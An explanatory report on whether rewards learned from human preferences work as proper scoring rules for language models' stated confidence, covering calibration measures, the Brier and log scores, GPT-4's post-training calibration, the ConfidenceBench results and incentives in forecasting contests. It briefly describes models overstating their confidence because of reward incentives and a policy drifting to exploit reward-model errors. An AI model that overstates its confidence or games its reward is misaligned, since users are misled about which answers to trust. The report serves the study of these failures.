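# Can rewards learned from human preferences act as proper scoring rules for a language model's stated confidence?

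## Calibration, scoring rules and preference training

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. The idea comes from meteorology. In 1950 Glenn Brier sought a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs, and economists, psychologists and forecasting websites have used such rules since.

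Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make a kind of forecast when they say how sure they are of an answer. A model asked for Australia's capital can answer "Canberra" and add that it is 95% sure, or it can write "probably Canberra". That number or phrase is the model's stated confidence. It is separate from the probabilities the model computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which exist whether or not the model states its confidence.

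Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. Nobody designed this reward to elicit honest probabilities. It might still do so if people reliably prefer answers whose confidence fits the facts, or it might encourage something else, such as sounding sure.

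### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads tumour scans. If the network is calibrated, 40% of the tumours to which it gives a 40% chance of malignancy are malignant.

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has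 higher confidence than every wrong one.

For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (size of group ÷ number of answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose three invented models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

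| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50, 30% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, 15 of 50 | 60% | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 99% on 50, 80% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, 15 of 50 | 60% | 0.295 | 0.81 |

Model C sorts its answers exactly as well as model B, but only 30% of the answers it marks "80%" are right. Its ECE is the average of a 9-point gap and a 50-point gap. Model A has a perfect ECE, but it gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so a user can't tell which answers to check. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the same problem in weather forecasting in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A forecast that repeats the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, their term for how concentrated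 a forecast is.

Real models also show this split between calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then compared several confidence scores for the same answers, 63.0% of which were correct. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of only 0.55 but an ECE of 0.10. A developer who looked only at ECE would pick the probe, even though it barely tells right answers from wrong ones.

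Rewarding low ECE makes the problem worse. In an example from Hartline, Hu and Wu, each of many events has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. A forecaster who reports every true probability has an ECE of at least 1/3, however many events there are. The honest reports are all different, so each forms its own group, and the single outcome in that group is 0 or 1, at least 1/3 away from the report. Wider groups do not solve the problem. For every calibration measure known before their paper, Hartline and colleagues find that repeating the observed average does at least as well as any other set of reports, whatever the outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) attributes this to coarseness, because such a measure can rank a less informative forecaster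 higher simply because that forecaster's reports take fewer distinct values.

ECE is useful for checking a model after training but is a poor training objective, and the known repairs have limits. Hartline, Hu and Wu split the reports at a random threshold, square the total gap between reports and outcomes on each side, and average over thresholds. They prove that honest reports minimise the expected result when a batch of forecasts is scored together. When events arrive one after another, a forecaster can adjust later reports to offset chance errors in earlier ones. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure in this setting can make honesty exactly optimal while ensuring that the error vanishes for calibrated forecasters and does not vanish for miscalibrated ones.

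### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

The older solution is to drop the groups and score each forecast on its own. Write c for the stated confidence, and let the outcome be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule is then just two payments, S(c, 1) for a right answer and S(c, 0) for a wrong one. A forecaster who believes the answer has chance p of being right expects

S(c; p) = p · S(c, 1) + (1 − p) · S(c, 0).

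The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(c; p) for every belief p and every report c, so no misreport scores higher than reporting p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when c = p, so every misreport scores lower. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. It also warns that the literature uses two sign conventions, rewards to maximise and penalties to minimise. The scores below are rewards, as in training.

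The Brier score is the squared gap between report and outcome, (c − outcome)². With a minus sign it becomes a reward, and its expected value is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report c is 2p(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)c, which simplifies to 2(p − c). It is positive when c is below the belief p, zero when the two are equal and negative when c is above p. The expected reward therefore has a single peak at c = p, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

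The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c), with derivative p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c)/(c(1 − c)). The denominator is positive for c between 0 and 1, so the derivative has the same sign as p − c, and the expected reward again peaks at c = p. Unlike the Brier reward, which never falls below −1, the log score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who claims 100% and is wrong receives minus infinity.

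Both rules belong to one family, which Leonard Savage described in 1971 and for which Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version. Fix a report c and look at the expected payment as the belief p varies: it is a straight line. An honest forecaster sits, at each p, on the highest of all these lines. Call that height G(p). The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always a convex curve, one that bends upwards, and the line for report c touches the curve exactly at p = c. So each report corresponds to a tangent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) turns this into a recipe: draw the tangent to the curve at the report and read off its height at 1, which is the payment for a right answer. Its height at 0 is the payment for a wrong one. In symbols,

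S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c) and S(c, 0) = G(c) − cG′(c).

By the theorem, any convex curve yields a proper rule in this way, and every proper rule for yes-or-no events comes from such a curve, under a mild condition that excludes some infinite scores. Strictly proper rules are those whose curve has no straight stretches.

The picture also gives the price of a lie. A forecaster with belief p who reports c earns the height of the wrong tangent at p, where honesty would have earned the height of the curve. The shortfall,

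G(p) − G(c) − G′(c)(p − c),

is what mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score G(p) = p² − p, and the shortfall works out to exactly (p − c)², the squared distance between belief and report. (Gneiting and Raftery sum the Brier score over both outcomes, which doubles these figures.) For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

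Under the Brier score, a small exaggeration adds very little to the penalty and a large one adds a lot. The three invented models have average Brier penalties of 0.24 for model A, 0.15 for model B and 0.279 for model C. Model C's penalty consists of the same 0.15 as model B's, for the uncertainty that remains within its two groups, plus 0.129 for misreporting. A and B have the same ECE, but B has a much better Brier score because its reports are more informative. Since the Brier score also depends on how informative the reports are, it is no substitute for a calibration measure. Hartline, Hu and Wu note that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can keep a positive squared error forever.

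Gneiting and Raftery derive from Savage's result that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the score for a right answer must rise with stated confidence and the score for a wrong answer must fall. A learned reward that rises with stated confidence whether the answer is right or wrong is therefore not strictly proper.

### Two payments that fail

The figures compare the expected rewards under four reward rules, at four levels of stated confidence, for a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right.

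| Payment | Report 50% | Report 70% | Report 90% | Report 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minus the absolute gap | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.30 |
| Minus the Brier score | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Log score | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |

The first row is the flat reward for correctness that developers commonly use to train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It does not depend on the report at all, and the model may as well say 50% as 100%. Strictly speaking, this payment is still proper, because honesty never does worse than lying. Its curve is G(p) = p, a straight line, which is convex but not strictly so. The missing word "strictly" is the whole trouble. Training on the flat reward gives the model no reason to state any particular confidence, so what it ends up saying depends on habits it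 picked up elsewhere and on side effects of the training. Damani and colleagues object that the flat reward treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, and so encourages guessing. (Adding a Brier term to it is the obvious remedy.)

The absolute gap, |c − outcome|, encourages forecasters to overstate their certainty, even though it penalises confident wrong answers more than confident right ones. If a forecaster believes an answer has probability p of being right and reports confidence c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. At p = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4c, which falls steadily as c rises, so the best report is 100%. With a belief below 50%, the best report is 0%. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) uses this score as its example of an improper one.

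Up to a constant, the absolute-gap score is the probability that the forecaster's report assigned to what happened. It rises with confidence for right answers and falls with confidence for wrong ones, but it still rewards exaggeration. The squared gap avoids this only because its penalty for a wrong answer steepens as confidence grows. *Properization* (2018) shows how to fix the absolute gap by scoring the report that would have the best expected score given the forecaster's beliefs, instead of the report the forecaster made. The result is the zero-one rule, under which the score for a given outcome depends only on which side of 50% the forecaster was on. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, and a forecaster who believes 51% gets the same score as one who believes 99% on the same outcome.

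A scoring rule can only elicit what a forecaster believes, so an honest forecaster with poor beliefs is still miscalibrated. Training reduces this problem for a model because it averages the reward over many questions. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the forecaster who reports the true probability in each case, given the available information, gets the best average score. A model that maximised a strictly proper reward over a large set of questions would therefore be calibrated on those questions, because its stated confidence for each kind of question it can tell apart would match the share of its answers of that kind that are right.

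### Where the preference reward comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, popularized the standard three-step method. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it responds to requests. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to earn a high reward.

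A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer. It was more up to date, longer, more polite and more hedged, and we cannot tell from the recorded choice which of these qualities led to it.

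To turn choices into numbers, developers assume that each answer has a hidden quality r and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in quality. The Bradley–Terry model makes that chance

P(first preferred to second) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the loss

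−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

as small as possible on average over the comparisons. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing in this formula, so the data fix only differences between answers to a prompt, as Liu and colleagues explain. That is harmless for present purposes, since a constant shift does not move a peak.

This loss is a log score. The reward model assigns a probability to each answer the rater could choose, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. Preference training therefore already contains a strictly proper scoring rule. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, apart from a constant, the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and those that the reward model implies. With enough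 data and a flexible enough model, the fitted rewards reproduce the raters' choice probabilities, provided that some set of rewards can do so. The reward model is forecasting which answer the rater will pick, so whether an answer is right can affect the loss only through the raters' choices.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Left alone, the policy would drift into odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and the goal becomes

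average reward − τ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model),

where τ sets the strength of the leash. In the ideal solution each answer keeps its original probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), up to a common factor. Small differences in reward can thus have large effects. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 0.5 more when it ends in "I'm 95% sure" than when it ends in "I'm 70% sure", and τ is 0.1. The odds of the first ending over the second then grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148.

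RLHF is now one of three parts of post-training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version November 2026). It comes after fine-tuning on instructions and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Stated confidence is partly style, because a "probably" changes the tone of a sentence as well as its claim, and a rater can react to either.

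All the pieces of the question are now in place. Let R₁(c) be the average preference reward for right answers that state confidence c, and R₀(c) the average for wrong ones. An answer with chance p of being right then has expected reward

p · R₁(c) + (1 − p) · R₀(c).

For the expected reward to peak when stated confidence c equals the chance p of being right, the slopes of the rewards for right and wrong answers, R₁ and R₀, must satisfy c · R₁′(c) = −(1 − c) · R₀′(c). At 90% confidence, a small increase in confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer nine times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. At 99%, it must lower it ninety-nine times as much. Raters are not shown this condition, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not enforce it, so the expected preference reward may not peak where stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

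## GPT-4 before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to what post-training does to calibration. Two plots in its limitations section show GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Straight after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, its ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, so the model had not become less capable.

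### What OpenAI measured

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and treated these as four separate forecasts. OpenAI then grouped the forecasts by probability and checked how often the letters in each group were correct.

The plots show GPT-4's token probabilities, which users normally don't see, rather than any confidence the model stated. They also compare the model before and after all of OpenAI's post-training, which included extra rewards for refusing harmful requests, so they can't isolate the effect of the learned preference reward.

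Theory would predict the pretrained model's good calibration. Pretraining grades each next-token forecast by the log score, so honest token probabilities score best.

Preference training scores the answer, and the probability behind it drops out. Suppose a model believes that A is right with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model answers A with probability q, it expects

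0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

This keeps rising until q reaches 1. Always answering A earns 0.80, while answering A only 80% of the time earns 0.68.

### The argument over the plots

Readers argued about the plots online that same month. Some thought they showed that GPT-4 had learned to exaggerate its confidence because raters rewarded it for doing so. Others replied that this misread the plots, because a helpful person who is 80% sure of A says "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than saying "B" one time in five. A model that does the same will look badly calibrated on OpenAI's plot without having misled anyone.

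The size of the error fits this reply quite well. If a model puts all its probability on one letter and is right on a share a of the questions, its chosen letters have confidence 1 and accuracy a. The other three letters have confidence 0, but one of them is right whenever the chosen letter is wrong. Averaged over all four letters, the ECE is (1 − a)/2. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the full MMLU, which would give an ECE of 0.068, against the measured 0.074. This is only a rough check, since OpenAI used a subset of MMLU and did not report the accuracy on it.

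The formula also means that an always-certain model looks better calibrated as it gets more accurate, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. This may partly explain a result in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability.

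Still, the reply doesn't explain everything. As one commenter pointed out, the post-trained model was much better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%, and a completely certain model would make no forecasts in either range.

The calculation above counts against another commenter's objection that a good reward should leave the model's probabilities honest on yes-or-no questions, because a rater has little to judge except the truth. The rater sees one answer and never the probability with which the model chose it, so the expected reward is linear in q and cannot peak at 0.8. The penalty for moving away from the starting model does not fix this. If that model gave A odds of 4 to 1, the ideal solution multiplies those odds by e^(d/τ), where d is A's lead in reward, so any lead pushes A above 80%.

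A rater can read "I'm 80% sure" and react to it, so a learned reward could be a proper scoring rule for stated confidence even though it can't be a strictly proper one for token probabilities. The side that defended GPT-4 over the plots thought that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule even when the model has to state its uncertainty as a number. Their reason was that the learned reward makes poor quantitative trade-offs, while honesty at 90% confidence, for instance, requires the nine-to-one trade-off derived earlier. This was a guess that OpenAI's plots could neither support nor refute.

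### Rescaling the token probabilities

If preference training only sharpens a model's token probabilities, it should be possible to flatten them again. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mainly studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found the largest ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. In a quick side experiment, they also tested a version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and its calibration seemed very poor.

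They then raised the temperature T, which divides the logarithms of the probabilities before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, odds of 32 to 1 shrink to 4 to 1, so a probability of 97% falls to 80%. This single setting largely repaired the calibration on three evaluations.

Changing the temperature never alters which option comes first and adds no knowledge, so the repair can work only if the trained model's probabilities still carried most of the information about which answers were doubtful. The formula for the ideal solution suggests this will happen if an option's reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of its original probability. Training then raises every probability to the same power, and a single temperature undoes it exactly. If the reward model favors some answers for reasons unrelated to their original probability, no single temperature can undo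 the change. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

Later work suggests that a single temperature is often too crude. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a method to predict a separate temperature for each token, on the grounds that RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts for different tokens. The method improved calibration on three benchmarks by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods.

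The sharpening has persisted in later models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. The sharpening also doesn't depend on a separate reward model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, was the worst calibrated of the methods it compares.

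Flattening a model's token probabilities does little to change the words it uses to express confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), researchers set the temperature to its maximum, and the models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges. They concluded that calibrating a model's probabilities and calibrating its language are separate problems.

### Asking the model how sure it is

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the stated confidence of five models trained with RLHF: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. It used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), 1,000 from SciQ (school science) and 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

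Most of these companies did not give outsiders access to token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking the model each question ten times and calculating the most common answer's share of the ten. Separately, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was right. In another version, they asked the model for four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the one it rated most likely. These are the ECEs for GPT-4.

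| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated confidence scores better than its sampled probabilities in every column. Tian and colleagues also let GPT-4 express its confidence in words, by choosing from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people, and the ECEs were 0.051, 0.148 and 0.241.

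Stated confidence and sampled probabilities can differ a lot within a single model, so people were right to warn against reading stated confidence off OpenAI's plots. But this difference is weaker evidence for RLHF than it may look, because sampled probabilities that training has pushed towards 0 and 1 are easy to improve on. On TruthfulQA, even the best numerical prompt in the table left GPT-4's confidence about 20 points from its accuracy. On SciQ, Claude 1's stated confidence with one guess had a worse ECE than sampling (0.265 against 0.216). After fitting a temperature to each method, GPT-4's stated confidence with one guess no longer has a better Brier score than sampling on TriviaQA (0.084 against 0.077), though it still has a much better one on TruthfulQA (0.227 against 0.362).

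The prompt also has a large effect. Asking for four guesses cut GPT-4's error on the same SciQ questions by almost three quarters. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. If the training reward had made honest confidence the best policy for every prompt, and training had found that policy, the difference would probably have been smaller.

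The experiment includes no stated confidence from before RLHF, so it cannot show whether preference training made stated confidence better or worse. The researchers compared Llama-2-70B's log probabilities before and after RLHF and found that it generally worsened them, as it had for GPT-4. Making the same comparison for stated confidence requires models whose earlier versions are available, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) did this with open models.

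### Stated confidence in 2026

Some newer models state their confidence much better than this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. Fifty questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty required exact calculation, and fifty asked for a particular word from a well-known text. The last fifty had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models had to give a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and were told that 25 meant a random guess.

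The table shows some of the results, along with those of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is roughly the Brier score each would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, like model A in the invented example earlier.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
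| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores far better than it would with constant confidence, so users can use its stated confidence to tell good answers from bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored no worse by always stating 69%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by always stating 55%, because it gave most of its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and the high-confidence answers were often wrong. The volunteer knew less than the best models but gained the most from varying the stated confidence.

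Within a family, the larger model generally did better. Newer models did not always do better. Flash-Lite, among Google's most recent models in the test, came last by a wide margin. Opus 4.6's average confidence was below its accuracy on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often.

These questions may inflate the models' scores somewhat. A quarter of them are designed to be unknowable, and a model that recognises them and gives a confidence of 25% easily improves its Brier score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also note that the stated confidence levels may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. All three companies have since released newer models, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

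Opus 4.6's modestly stated confidence is evidence against the idea that preference training always ends in overconfidence. But it doesn't show that the preference reward encourages good calibration. The benchmark includes no versions of the models from before post-training, and a model can learn to state sensible probabilities from other parts of its training, such as rewards for answers that a program can check or examples of well-hedged writing.

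## Forecasting contests and what a comparison can teach a reward model

ConfidenceBench scores each model separately. In preference training, a rater picks between two answers, so an answer does well by beating the other. Many forecasting contests have the same structure. The organisers compute a proper score for every entrant, but only the best scorer wins a prize, and this changes what entrants should report.

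### Why contestants exaggerate

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care partly about their own score and partly about beating a rival. They found that a forecaster who wants to win should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, a second believes 90%, and the better score wins. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples their chance of winning.

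People do this in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament, held on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled the games and what the other entrants would probably submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) criticise tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus for creating the same incentive, since only the top few places earn money.

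Larger contests can make the problem worse. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study contests in which all entrants hold the same belief. They look for equilibria, which are sets of reports where no entrant can gain by changing only their own report. Once there are enough entrants for the number of events, every equilibrium in which entrants don't randomise consists entirely of reports of 0% and 100%.

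Suppose four entrants forecast a single event, and all of them think it has a 70% chance. In the only equilibrium where no one randomizes, three say 100% and one says 0%. Each of the three wins 23% of the time, and the fourth wins 30% of the time. If one of the three switched to an honest 70%, they would never win, because someone at 100% or 0% would always be closer to the outcome. The fourth would gain nothing by switching to 70%, because they would still win only when the event didn't happen. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how likely the event was from the winner's report. The average report, 75%, is still quite informative, and Frongillo and colleagues prove that the mix of reports approaches the true probabilities as entrants are added.

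Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Overconfident reports from a contest are therefore weak evidence that the forecasters' beliefs are poorly calibrated.

### Making the chance of winning a straight line

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) states the general principle behind these results, which is that true probabilities don't maximise a reward that is a non-linear function of a proper score. A prize for first place is an extreme case, because it pays nothing for any score below the best. But if the function is linear, so that the chance of winning equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the entrant's score, the report with the best expected score also has the best chance of winning.

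Some forecasters believed that contests with many events would encourage nearly truthful reports without any special design. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) tested this belief mathematically and found it partly right. Suppose the chance of winning the whole contest, as a function of one event's score, stays within ε of a straight line with slope β. If the relationship were exactly linear, reporting r instead of the belief p would lower the chance of winning by β(p − r)², by the formula for the Brier shortfall given earlier. Departures from the line can offset at most 2ε of that loss, so the best report lies within √(2ε/β) of the belief.

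Monroe and colleagues prove that this bound becomes small for two evenly matched entrants who are uncertain about each other's reports. The difference between their total scores then varies widely, and an entrant's chance of winning changes smoothly and only slightly with the score on a single event. Having sixteen times as many events roughly halves the bound.

The entrants have to stay evenly matched, though, and a contest over many events tends to favor the better forecaster. *Who has the best probabilities?* calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are 10% off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, but only a 2% chance over 400.

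A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, to understate. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, one forecaster knows which way each event will probably go, while the others know nothing and say 50%. Suppose the more likely result has a 90% chance each time. A forecaster who always reports r for that result beats the others when the share of events that go the likely way is above (r + 0.5)/2. Honestly reporting 90% therefore wins only if more than 70% of events go that way, while reporting 70% wins if more than 60% do. The lower report reduces the leader's expected score but makes a win more likely. Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive to hedge remains however many events there are. They also expect exaggeration to return when a contest has more than two strong entrants, because each must then beat the best of the others.

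Witkowski and colleagues restore exact honesty by building the straight line into the rules. They first show that a contest without randomness can't make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while an entrant has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery. With two entrants, and scores between 0 and 1 such as one minus the Brier score, the first entrant wins with probability

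1/2 + 1/2 × (own score − rival's score).

An entrant can't change the rival's score, so they can raise their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which is highest when they report honestly. The idea comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), in which each forecaster is paid relative to the average payment of the others. The log score doesn't work here because its unlimited penalty would push the chance of winning below zero.

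The lottery often gives the prize to a worse forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, with two entrants and one event, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts picks the more accurate forecaster more often without sometimes favouring the less accurate one. The problem is worse with many entrants. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that the lottery needs on the order of n log n events to find the best of n forecasters, while the ordinary contest would need only log n if everyone were honest. They know of no meaningful competition that has used this kind of lottery.

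Srinivasan and colleagues blame the noise in outcomes. When an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% loses to one who said 40%. They prove that, for a broad range of distributions, a contest without a lottery can have an honest equilibrium if it scores entrants against the underlying probability. Nobody knows that probability, so their design scores each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, fitted to the outcomes. Like the organiser of an ordinary contest, a rater who looks up an answer learns only whether it is right or wrong.

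### Two answers in front of a rater

This invented example uses figures calculated for this report. A model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The rater sees the answer twice, once with a stated confidence of 70% and once with 100%, and learns whether it is right. A decisive rater always picks the version with the better Brier score. A lottery rater picks at random, with the probabilities that Witkowski and colleagues propose.

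| | If right | If wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for "70%" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier penalty for "100%" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a decisive rater picks "100%" | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that a lottery rater picks "100%" | 54.5% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

The decisive rater applies a strictly proper scoring rule without error, yet prefers the exaggerated version 70% of the time. The exaggerated version scores better by only 0.09 in those cases and worse by 0.51 in the other 30%, but each choice counts equally, whatever the size of the difference. The lottery rater's chance of choosing an answer depends on that size, so it chooses the honest version more often than the exaggerated one.

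A third version says 50%, and its penalty is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. The decisive rater ranks the versions 100%, 70%, 50% if the answer is right, and in the reverse order if it is wrong. The honest 70% version never comes first, although it has the best average score. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) borrows the term "compromise candidate" from voting theory for an option like this, which wins few contests but does best overall.

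The Brier score, the log score and the absolute gap all depend only on the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, and all get worse as that distance grows. Decisive raters would therefore make the same choices in every possible pair whichever of the three they used. The first two are strictly proper and the absolute gap isn't, but no amount of data from decisive raters can show which rule they used.

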